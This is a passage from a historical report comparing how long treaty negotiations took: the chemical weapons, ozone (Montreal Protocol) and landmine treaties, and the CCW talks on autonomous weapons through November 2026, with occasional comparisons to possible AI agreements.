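This report sets the boundary between the agenda stage and the negotiation at 18 April 1984, the date of the American draft, which is within months of the mandate. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives 12 years of negotiations, which fits a start in 1980, when the working group was formed. Bush's *Statement on Completion of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) gives "more than 20 years". The 1980 date would shorten the agenda stage to 139 months and lengthen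 the negotiation to 150, but it is the weaker choice because the working group had no authority to draft a treaty.

The convention took 24 years to go from agenda item to text. Negotiators spent about the first two and a half debating whether to separate biological weapons from chemical ones. For the next sixteen and a half, until August 1987, they mainly disputed whether foreign inspectors could enter a country and go where they needed to. They spent the last five on details and on the reserves that governments hoped to keep.

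By this count, verification was at issue for about two-thirds of the time, but most of that delay was political. The deadlock ended in 1987 because the Soviet leadership changed its mind about letting foreign inspectors in, not because of any new instrument or inspection technique. The technical work on chemical lists, trial inspections and trade secrets accounts for perhaps five years, and the United States held on to its reserve stockpile for most of those. Verification was still a real obstacle, since Soviet secrecy would have mattered much less if the treaty had needed no inspections, as the quick agreement on biological weapons suggests.

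Bennett cites the convention as a case of "flawless timing". The superpowers had agreed on some provisions by 1980, and it certainly took years for a political opening to follow. Wan and colleagues think verified agreements depend on mutual trust when both sides feel highly vulnerable. For chemical weapons, that trust came only as the Cold War was ending. Governments had by then been discussing the text for nineteen years, and they needed five more to finish it.

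## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1974 to 1990

On 16 September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. These industrial chemicals damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Talks on the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, had opened about nine months earlier, but scientists had first warned about CFCs thirteen years earlier, so the diplomacy looks fast or slow depending on which date you count from.

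### From a warning to a mandate

Manufacturers liked CFCs for spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they are barely toxic and very stable. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability lets CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. They based this prediction on chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

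In 1977 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) convened experts in Washington, who agreed on a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, essentially a research programme. On 25 May that year UNEP's Governing Council, made up of member governments, first took up the subject and set up a Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer. *Experiences from Environmental Treaty Negotiations* (Kummer Peiry, 2021) describes how countries with large research programmes shared their findings in the committee.

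Some governments acted before there was a treaty. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans around that time. Spray cans were the easiest place to start because effective substitutes cost less than CFCs. In April 1980 the Governing Council made a non-binding recommendation that other countries cut their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types, and stop adding production capacity. The negotiating mandate came on 26 May 1981, when the Council decided to begin work on a global framework convention, according to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985).

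### A quarrel between industrial countries

The working group first met in Stockholm in January 1982, with a draft from Finland, Norway and Sweden. Over the next three years, experts from 50 states attended at least one session. They made fairly steady progress on research, information-sharing and institutions. But the Nordic countries also proposed limits on CFCs, which split the industrial countries into two camps.

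The Toronto group, six countries including the United States, Canada and Sweden, offered a menu of options that relied heavily on cutting CFCs in spray cans. The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, wanted to cap CFC production capacity and make a smaller cut in spray-can use. Each camp was proposing roughly what it had already done at home. The American delegate objected that the European cap was far above current production, so irreparable damage might occur before the cap had any effect. The EEC's delegate replied that the menu amounted to a short-term ban on spray cans and ignored every other use of CFCs.

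Figures that UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, gave the group in January 1985 supported both criticisms. Production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1983 was 21 per cent below its 1974 peak, but it was rising again. Since 1976, their use in spray cans had fallen by 51 per cent, while other uses had grown by 56 per cent. A ban on spray cans would not have covered those other uses, and a cap well above current production would have let them keep growing.

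The scientific evidence was also inconclusive. Tolba acknowledged that each year had brought new and often contradictory assessments, and that measurements did not yet show a significant loss of ozone from human activity. The European chemical manufacturers' federation presented calculations indicating that the threat would be "a distant one" even if CFC use grew significantly.

### The Vienna Convention

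The group sent both proposals to a conference in Vienna as alternative texts. Delegates could not choose between them, so on 22 March 1985 they adopted a convention that contained neither. UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) requires parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, cooperate on research, exchange information and meet regularly, but it sets no reduction targets for any chemical.

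The conference also passed a resolution asking UNEP to convene a new working group on a CFC protocol and authorising a second conference to adopt the result, "if possible in 1987". The resolution was perhaps the most useful thing the conference did, because a framework can let governments postpone the difficult part for ever, and the resolution gave them a date to return to it.

*Legal and Procedural Lessons From International Treaties for Multilateral Tax Treaty Negotiations* (Di Filippo, Tombolesi and colleagues, 2025) explains why states use this method. A framework convention is as legally binding as its protocols, but it can be vague enough for states to join while they still disagree about specific duties. In the ozone talks, the framework came first partly by accident. Governments had intended a framework from 1981, but they were also drafting a CFC protocol by January 1984, and several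 wanted to adopt the two together. Singapore has since proposed a framework convention for AI, though whether the method would suit AI is a separate question.

### The ozone hole

On 16 May 1985, eight weeks after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station had dropped by around 40 per cent since the 1970s, a decline unlike anything models had predicted.

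Governments had asked for a protocol before they heard of this discovery. UNEP's Governing Council made its own formal decision on 23 May, a week after the paper, following the Vienna resolution. The hole did add urgency. In 1987, Argentina's delegate pointed out that the depletion extended almost to his country's southern border.

Delegates did not know what had caused the ozone hole. Some scientists suspected chlorine from CFCs, while others thought shifting air currents or solar activity might explain it. When the protocol talks opened in December 1986, UNEP's deputy director cited the hole as a recent development but named no cause, as UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) shows. The conclusions that the talks' scientific group drew up the following April rest on models of gradual worldwide depletion and do not mention the hole.

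Governments agreed on the treaty before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. Research aircraft were flying through the hole while delegates met in Montreal. The first results, which scientists announced two weeks after the treaty's adoption, pointed strongly to chlorine. A broader international review largely settled the question in March 1988.

In April 1987, West Germany's delegate said his government would not wait for proof that CFCs harmed human health, because they act so slowly that proof would probably come too late for effective countermeasures. An American colleague had made a similar point in February, saying that engineers build safeguards into a bridge without first proving that it would collapse.

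### From December 1986 to September 1987

UNEP prepared for the talks with a two-part workshop in 1986. Participants first reviewed CFC production, use and existing regulation, then compared ways to control the chemicals. When delegates met in Geneva on 1 December, they therefore had a common set of background papers, as well as the fifth revised draft of a protocol.

The negotiators still disagreed widely. The United States wanted a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. The EEC offered to limit production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, possibly at 1986 levels, with a review later. One delegate warned that freezing production would give existing producers a monopoly. Canada suggested national emission limits based 75 per cent on a country's economic output and 25 per cent on its population. An expert from a developing country objected that this discriminated against the poor.

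At the second session, in February 1987, European and American delegates still relied on different predictions of ozone loss. Tolba worried that this would become an excuse for doing nothing. On 9 and 10 April UNEP brought the main modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, where they compared their models' results for the same nine scenarios for CFC controls. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), the differences between models were mostly smaller than each model's margin of error. The modellers predicted that a true global freeze would keep ozone loss below 2 per cent by 2050, but concluded that controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12 was not enough. Tolba told delegates that month that they could no longer cite scientific dissent as a reason to oppose regulation.

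The EEC had accepted a freeze in February, and in April it accepted a 20 per cent cut. Switzerland wanted 50 per cent within five years, and Tolba wanted production to reach zero by 2000. Heads of delegation continued the talks in Brussels in June, and lawyers edited the text in The Hague in July. UNEP's draft for the Montreal conference still had two options for the start of a 50 per cent cut, eight years or ten.

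Under UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), parties had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989. They then had to cut it to 20 per cent below that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent below it from July 1998, with similar limits on production. They also agreed to freeze consumption of three halons, which are used to fight fires, a few years after the treaty took effect. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person could delay these limits by ten years.

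"Consumption" here means production plus imports minus exports. The EEC had wanted to regulate production, because officials can count what factories make. The Nordic countries and North Americans preferred to regulate emissions, which do the damage but are harder to measure. Both sides could accept the formula.

### Industry and trade

American industry accepted international limits on CFCs before European industry did. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of American producers and users, agreed to international limits on the growth of CFC production. Its members faced the prospect of stricter rules at home, and a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too. In February 1987 the American delegate told the talks that his country's chemical industry was willing to develop substitutes and support controls, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group*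 (1987). He contrasted this with countries whose delegations included industry representatives.

European producers were slower, and in April they were still disputing the growth rates in the Würzburg scenarios. The scientific group listed several promising substitutes, but no company had been making them in commercial quantities in 1985. Governments therefore committed to a 50 per cent cut without knowing exactly what would replace the CFCs, although the long timetable gave companies a strong reason to find out.

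Governments that accepted limits had to worry that factories in countries outside the treaty could take over the market they were giving up, leaving the ozone layer no better off. In January 1985 the EEC called imports and exports "irrelevant", assuming every country would join. By February 1987 it supported a total ban on CFC imports from non-parties, and in April the United States said the treaty should make staying out unprofitable.

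The protocol restricted trade with non-parties in steps. Parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Within three years they had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban those imports too. Within five years they had to decide whether they could also restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. A non-party could escape the import bans if it complied with the limits and supplied data to prove it. From 1993, parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when they calculated their own consumption, so those exports counted against their limits.

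### Nine months or thirteen years?

| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 25 May 1977: UNEP's Governing Council first takes up the ozone layer | 26 May 1981: mandate for a framework convention | 48 months |
| Negotiation | 26 May 1981 | 16 September 1987: adoption of the protocol | 76 months |
| Ratification | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989: entry into force | 16 months |

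The negotiation stage took 46 months to reach the Vienna Convention and another 30 to reach the protocol. 1981 is a better starting date than 1985 because governments started drafting a binding text in 1981 and argued about CFC limits for much of the time before Vienna. The mandate for actual limits arguably came only with the Vienna resolution of March 1985, and counting from then would lengthen the agenda stage to 94 months and shorten the negotiation to 30.

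The nine months (more exactly, nine and a half) run from the first session in Geneva to the adoption in Montreal, and show how long delegates needed to agree on limits once most other things were in place. Governments took thirteen years to turn a scientific warning into a treaty, counting from Molina and Rowland's paper to the same date. That includes nearly three years before UNEP's Governing Council discussed the matter, which fall outside all three stages. Counting from the ozone hole paper gives 28 months, which would fit the French Center for AI Safety's claim that some treaties took under two and a half years from a credible threat.

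Any use of the nine months as a model should account for what the delegates inherited. After ten years of exchanges through the Coordinating Committee, scientists knew each other's work, which probably helped UNEP arrange the comparison in Würzburg at short notice. The delegates also had an existing forum with experienced people in it, such as the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang, who presided over the Vienna conference, chaired the protocol talks and then presided in Montreal. The convention already provided for protocols, regular meetings, amendments and withdrawal, so they did not have to invent a legal form. They also inherited an old draft, which was in its fourth revision at the Vienna conference and its seventh in Montreal.

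Ratification was quick because the negotiators had written a date into the treaty. It would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and if the Vienna Convention was in force by then. The second condition was more awkward, because only seven countries had ratified the convention by December 1986. Governments apparently saw little reason to ratify a framework quickly until a protocol depended on it. In Montreal the EEC promised to ratify the convention in time for the protocol to start on schedule. The convention took effect on 22 September 1988, three and a half years after its adoption.

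### Changing the limits without a new treaty

The negotiators knew the science would change, so they required expert reviews starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that. They also created two procedures for acting on the reviews.

An **adjustment** changes the size or timing of the cuts for chemicals that the treaty already controls, or the figures for how much ozone each one destroys. Parties must receive the proposal six months before the meeting and must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, but under the 1987 rules that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. This stopped many small users from outvoting the few countries that used most of the CFCs. The decision binds every party without ratification, including those that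 voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after parties receive official notice. A government that cannot accept an adjustment can only leave the treaty, which most parties cannot do in their first four years.

Controlling a new chemical or changing the treaty's other rules requires an **amendment**. Parties can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority too, but it binds only the states that ratify it. UNEP's *Report of the First Session of the Third Meeting* explains that the lawyers preparing the 1990 meeting therefore produced two texts, one for ratification and one as a decision of the parties.

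The 1987 text also made it harder to cancel the 50 per cent cut than to tighten it. The cut would apply automatically unless a two-thirds majority voted otherwise, and that majority had to represent two-thirds of consumption, rather than the half required for tightening.

### London, June 1990

By the time the parties met in London, the case for going further was much stronger. The 1988 review had found ozone losses outside Antarctica as well. In the same month as the review, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments meeting in Helsinki in May 1989 declared that they wanted to phase out CFCs by 2000.

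On 29 June 1990 the parties used the adjustment procedure to bring the 50 per cent cut in the original five CFCs forward from 1998 to 1995, and to add an 85 per cent cut from 1997 and a complete phase-out by 2000. They also agreed to end halon production and consumption by 2000, except for essential uses. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They were binding on all parties a little over eight months after being agreed.

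Other changes needed an amendment. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) requires parties to phase out ten more CFCs and the solvent carbon tetrachloride by 2000, and the solvent methyl chloroform by 2005. The amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting, and bound only the states that had ratified it.

It also changed the majority needed for future adjustments. A vote still needs a two-thirds majority, but this must now include majorities of both the developing countries that qualify for the ten-year delay and the other parties, counting only those present and voting, so neither group can outvote the other. The parties' share of world consumption no longer matters.

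Developing countries gained money as well as votes, because the amendment created a Multilateral Fund to pay their agreed extra costs of complying with the limits. China and India had stayed out of the protocol despite its trade rules, which suggests the threat of losing trade was not enough to bring in every large country. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

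## The Ottawa landmine treaty, 1992 to 1999

The treaty against anti-personnel landmines was the quickest of the four. Governments went from a negotiating mandate to a finished text in nine months, and the treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, less than two and a half years after Canada invited other countries to sign one. They moved fast partly because they went ahead without the countries that objected. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined, and five European members have recently left.

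### A campaign and a weak compromise

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes too close, sometimes decades after the war in which soldiers laid it. In October 1992 six non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). According to the ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the founders had worked in mined areas on several continents and concluded that only a complete ban would solve the problem.

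Governments were discussing mines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty forum that later took up autonomous weapons. Its 1980 protocol restricted how armies used mines. A conference to revise the protocol opened in September 1995 and closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996. By then more than 40 states wanted a total ban, but the CCW works by consensus, so delegates settled for tighter restrictions. They also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, which left room to argue that a mine with another main purpose was exempt.

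Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall that many people considered this the strictest agreement possible at the time. Both represented the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in the later talks. Governments adopted a total ban sixteen months after the CCW conference closed.

### Canada sets a date

Canada invited the states that favoured a ban to Ottawa, where 50 of them met from 3 to 5 October 1996 and 24 more countries observed. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked governments to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The ICBL, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General supported him at once. But he had not warned the other governments, and only about 50 had publicly endorsed a ban.

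Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. On 10 December the UN General Assembly urged states to "pursue vigorously" a binding ban and to finish it as soon as possible. *Adoption of the Convention*, a chronology from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's secretariat, gives the vote as 155 to none, with ten abstentions. The resolution was the negotiating mandate but did not name a forum. The United States preferred the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that had negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, also by consensus. Canada, Austria and about eight other governments organised their own meetings instead.

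The first meeting, in Vienna in February 1997, brought 111 governments together to comment on the Austrian draft. In April, 121 met in Bonn to discuss inspection. About 155 went to Brussels in June, where 97 signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban and sent Austria's third draft to a final conference in Oslo. The Oslo conference opened on 1 September and adopted the treaty on 18 September, a few days ahead of schedule.

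### How the procedure saved time

Any state could attend the Oslo conference, but only those that had endorsed the Brussels declaration could vote. Negotiators therefore did not have to argue about whether to ban mines, or about reserves like those that had delayed the chemical weapons treaty.

The Oslo rules also allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. This mattered when the United States announced on 18 August that it would take part. It wanted an exception for Korea, where American troops were stationed under a UN command along an armistice line, and another for anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that the other participants overwhelmingly rejected the American amendments. Under the CCW's rules, the United States could have held up the treaty until it got its way, but in Oslo it would have needed more than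 a third of the voting states on its side to do so. It pulled out about a month after its announcement. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, its involvement led to no substantive change in the draft.

The text was largely ready. Austria had borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention and the CCW, and much of its second draft, from March 1997, survived into the treaty. That draft dropped the word "primarily" from the definition of a mine. Negotiators still had substantive disputes, including over anti-vehicle mines fitted with devices that explode when somebody tampers with them. The treaty permits these mines.

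The treaty also has no inspectorate. In Bonn some governments argued that a ban would be ineffective without detailed verification, while others considered a clear prohibition more important. The ICRC had suggested an independent body to investigate reports of mine use, but it advised states not to let the question delay the ban. Under the final text, members report on their own stocks and minefields, and a majority can send a fact-finding mission if doubts persist. Negotiators avoided the kind of dispute over inspectors' access that had delayed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could accept weak verification more easily for mines, presumably because a hidden stock would be unlikely to decide a war.

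Campaigners do much of the monitoring instead. The ICBL has published an annual survey, *Landmine Monitor*, since 1999, but its researchers have no right to enter a military depot. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks, Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still have mines. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies.

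Dropping the consensus rule probably saved the most time. The same governments had debated landmines under that rule until May 1996 without agreeing on a ban. The comparison is imperfect because public pressure had also grown by 1997. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, and Maslen and Herby mention the press coverage as one reason for the conference's success. Majority voting also worked well partly because most objectors had stayed away. States later used similar methods to ban cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

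### Nine months of negotiation

| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | September 1995: CCW review conference opens | 10 December 1996: General Assembly resolution | about 15 months |
| Negotiation | 10 December 1996 | 18 September 1997: adoption in Oslo | 9 months |
| Ratification | 18 September 1997 | 1 March 1999: entry into force | 17 months |

The first date is the least certain. The agenda stage would last two months if counted from the Ottawa meeting of October 1996, the first among governments that wanted a ban, and nearly four years if counted from 1993, when France requested the CCW review. The opening of the review is a reasonable compromise, because it includes the failed attempt without treating every earlier discussion of mines as part of the ban. Campaigners waited almost five years from the founding of the ICBL to the adoption of the treaty, longer than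 any of these figures suggest.

The often-quoted fourteen months run from Axworthy's speech to the signing ceremony in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, where 122 states signed. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius also ratified the treaty at the ceremony. The treaty would enter into force about six months after the 40th ratification. No particular country had to ratify it, so the great powers could not delay it by staying out.

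The landmine treaty stands out for how quickly governments wrote it. Its ratification stage was a month longer than the Montreal Protocol's, and the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 took effect sooner, about two months after its signature, though it needed only three ratifications. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) quotes Canada's Library of Parliament, which calls the landmine treaty's entry into force the fastest of any multilateral arms treaty. That is wrong, at least if one counts the test ban.

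### What changed outside the treaty

Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, though many have needed extensions to finish clearing. By 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). The treaty does not bind the countries that stayed out, which include three of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

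Even so, production has become much rarer. More than 50 countries had made anti-personnel mines before the treaty. In 2025 Landmine Monitor still listed 12 producers, all outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing mines. The other 19 countries then outside the treaty, including former producers such as the United States, Israel and Egypt, were not on the list.

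The record on trade is less clear. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot explain that decision. In November and December 2024, the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, even though Ukraine is a member of the treaty and had promised not to acquire any. Iran has recently advertised mines for export.

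Landmine Monitor identified Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, all outside the treaty, as having laid mines between mid-2024 and October 2025. It reported no use by government forces of the other 27 states outside the treaty. Armed groups used mines in 13 countries, ten of them parties to the treaty. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the survey began, and Russia has laid them extensively in Ukraine since 2022.

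These figures are consistent with a stigma that affects non-parties too, but they do not prove one. Some armies may have lost interest because they had better weapons. Latvia's military commander argued in January 2024 that modern firepower could match or exceed the effect of mines.

Civilians have suffered because some heavily affected countries have not joined the treaty. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Just over half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined, going by the figures in The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Many of the Syrian victims were returning home after the Assad government fell, so old mines and munitions account for much of that toll. Leaving the largest powers out of an AI treaty would probably do more harm, since American and Chinese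 companies develop the most capable models.

### Five members leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister announced similar plans two weeks later, although he said his country faced no immediate military threat.

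A member can leave by giving six months' notice. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December; Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026; Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February 2026. The treaty no longer bars them from making, stockpiling or laying mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland had already indicated that they would start production.

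Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Landmine Monitor describes the suspension as unlawful, and Global Rift reports that Canada and the UN also reject it. If they are right, Ukraine remains bound by the ban.

The treaty had 166 members in late 2025. The five withdrawals then took effect, reducing that to 161, and Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts membership at 162 in November 2026. The treaty has lost few members, but all five countries that left are near Russia and may expect to use the mines.

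### Did speed make the treaty fragile?

The exits were arguably a delayed consequence of how the treaty was negotiated. The organisers went ahead without Russia, so its neighbours gave up a weapon that Russia kept. One state proposed in Oslo that members could use mines "under exceptional circumstances" for their national security, but the others rejected this escape clause because they thought it would undermine the whole treaty. With such a clause, the five states that left might have stayed.

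But a slower negotiation might not have solved either problem. Russia took part in the CCW review, which produced only weak limits, and nothing suggests that a few more years would have persuaded it to accept a ban. Delegates rejected the security exception because they disagreed with it, not because they ran out of time. The five countries also had years to study the text and see how it worked in practice before they joined. Lithuania joined in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012.

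Slow drafting has not guaranteed that members stay, either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took a decade to write, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. No state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its long negotiation is only one possible reason, since the treaty also includes Russia and has inspectors.

The war in Ukraine is a better explanation for the exits, although it did not make them inevitable. The five stayed in the treaty for three years after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. Some of their own officers saw no need to leave. The Finnish armed forces said in 2022 that they did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical capability, and Latvia's forces advised against withdrawal in January 2024. The Estonian commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could be defended without withdrawing, three months before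 his minister recommended leaving. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty and joined more than twenty other members in expressing concern about the withdrawals.

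## The talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The CCW, the forum that supporters of a landmine ban gave up on in 1996, began discussing autonomous weapons in November 2013. The talks are the oldest arms talks concerned with AI, but after thirteen years the CCW's members still have no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Supporters of a treaty had hoped for progress at a review conference in Geneva, which ended before dawn on 21 November 2026.

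### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A person picks the target for most weapons, but an autonomous weapon, once activated, uses its sensors and software to find and attack something that fits a target description. Government experts did not agree on a formal description of these weapons until 4 September 2026. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without a human operator intervening. It excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out decides the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents. A missile fired at a building that an officer has chosen would presumably not count.

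The experts may have agreed on the wording without agreeing on what it means. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final version drops this phrase. The group's chair said the meaning was the same, but the lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a military network, a sensor may spot a target, a second system confirm it and a third fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari argues that under the new wording it may be impossible to tell in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon, and he expects the question to return in any negotiations.

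### From questions to a draft text

The 2013 decision only told the chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions" that the technology raised, as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016 a review conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which held its first session in November 2017. Four years after taking up the subject, governments were still working out how to define it. Belgium's paper for that session, listed by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, was titled "Towards a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems".

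In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles. One confirms that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Another states that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding, and none prohibits a weapon.

After that, the group's instructions moved closer to a treaty in small steps. In December 2021, members told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Government of the Netherlands, calls this a "carefully crafted formula". An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so governments could accept the wording whether or not they wanted a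 treaty.

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 22 December 2023, asking Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views, and a second on 2 December 2024. In a July 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, Guterres had already urged states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. Some later press reports describe this as a deadline for launching negotiations, which would have been easier to meet, but states have missed that deadline too.

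In Geneva, the group's Dutch chair began circulating a "rolling text" of possible elements in 2024 and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

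The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In it, they called on states to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, to limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and to ensure that people can deactivate the weapons where feasible. They also called for safeguards against biased data and operators' tendency to trust a machine too readily.

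But the ICRC pointed out that the experts had mostly restated general legal principles, because they could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict. The report does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also does not ban those whose effects users cannot predict, although many states supported such a ban. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the report understates the progress made but is enough to start negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told a forum in New York that the report was "not the ceiling" but "the floor", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

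### Five days in Geneva

States had used procedure to prevent debate at earlier CCW meetings, for instance by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) describes how hard it was to find a delegation willing to chair this conference. Julien Thöni, a Swiss diplomat, eventually chaired it. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, 16 November, and the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

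Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a mandate to write a new protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining issues in negotiations instead of discussing them again. The United States preferred a non-binding document, which it said states could revise more easily as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. A third proposal, for a protocol by 2028, had the widest support.

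| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

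Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) puts the number at around 100 and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The CCW has 128 members, so supporters had a comfortable majority.

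The most detailed account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty. By Thursday evening delegates had bracketed as disputed all the operative parts of the proposal for a protocol. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared in the draft, though few people seemed to know what that meant. Supporters then gave up the protocol in stages, and by 2 a.m. on Saturday they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The official record does not name the objectors, but Thöni confirmed to reporters that some countries had rejected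 the word "negotiate".

### What the decision commits states to

In the final document, states set a 2028 deadline for the experts' report but no date for an accord, although news agencies reported that states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to 日本時事新聞, the experts must draft, by consensus, an instrument that specifies which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how to implement them. They will also consider whether states need to codify or develop the law. Their report must recommend a legal status for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session starts on 1 March 2027.

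This goes further than the 2023 instructions, because the experts can now write the instrument itself and not just its elements. The verb "elaborate" is not new, since members used it in 2021 when they told the group to elaborate measures.

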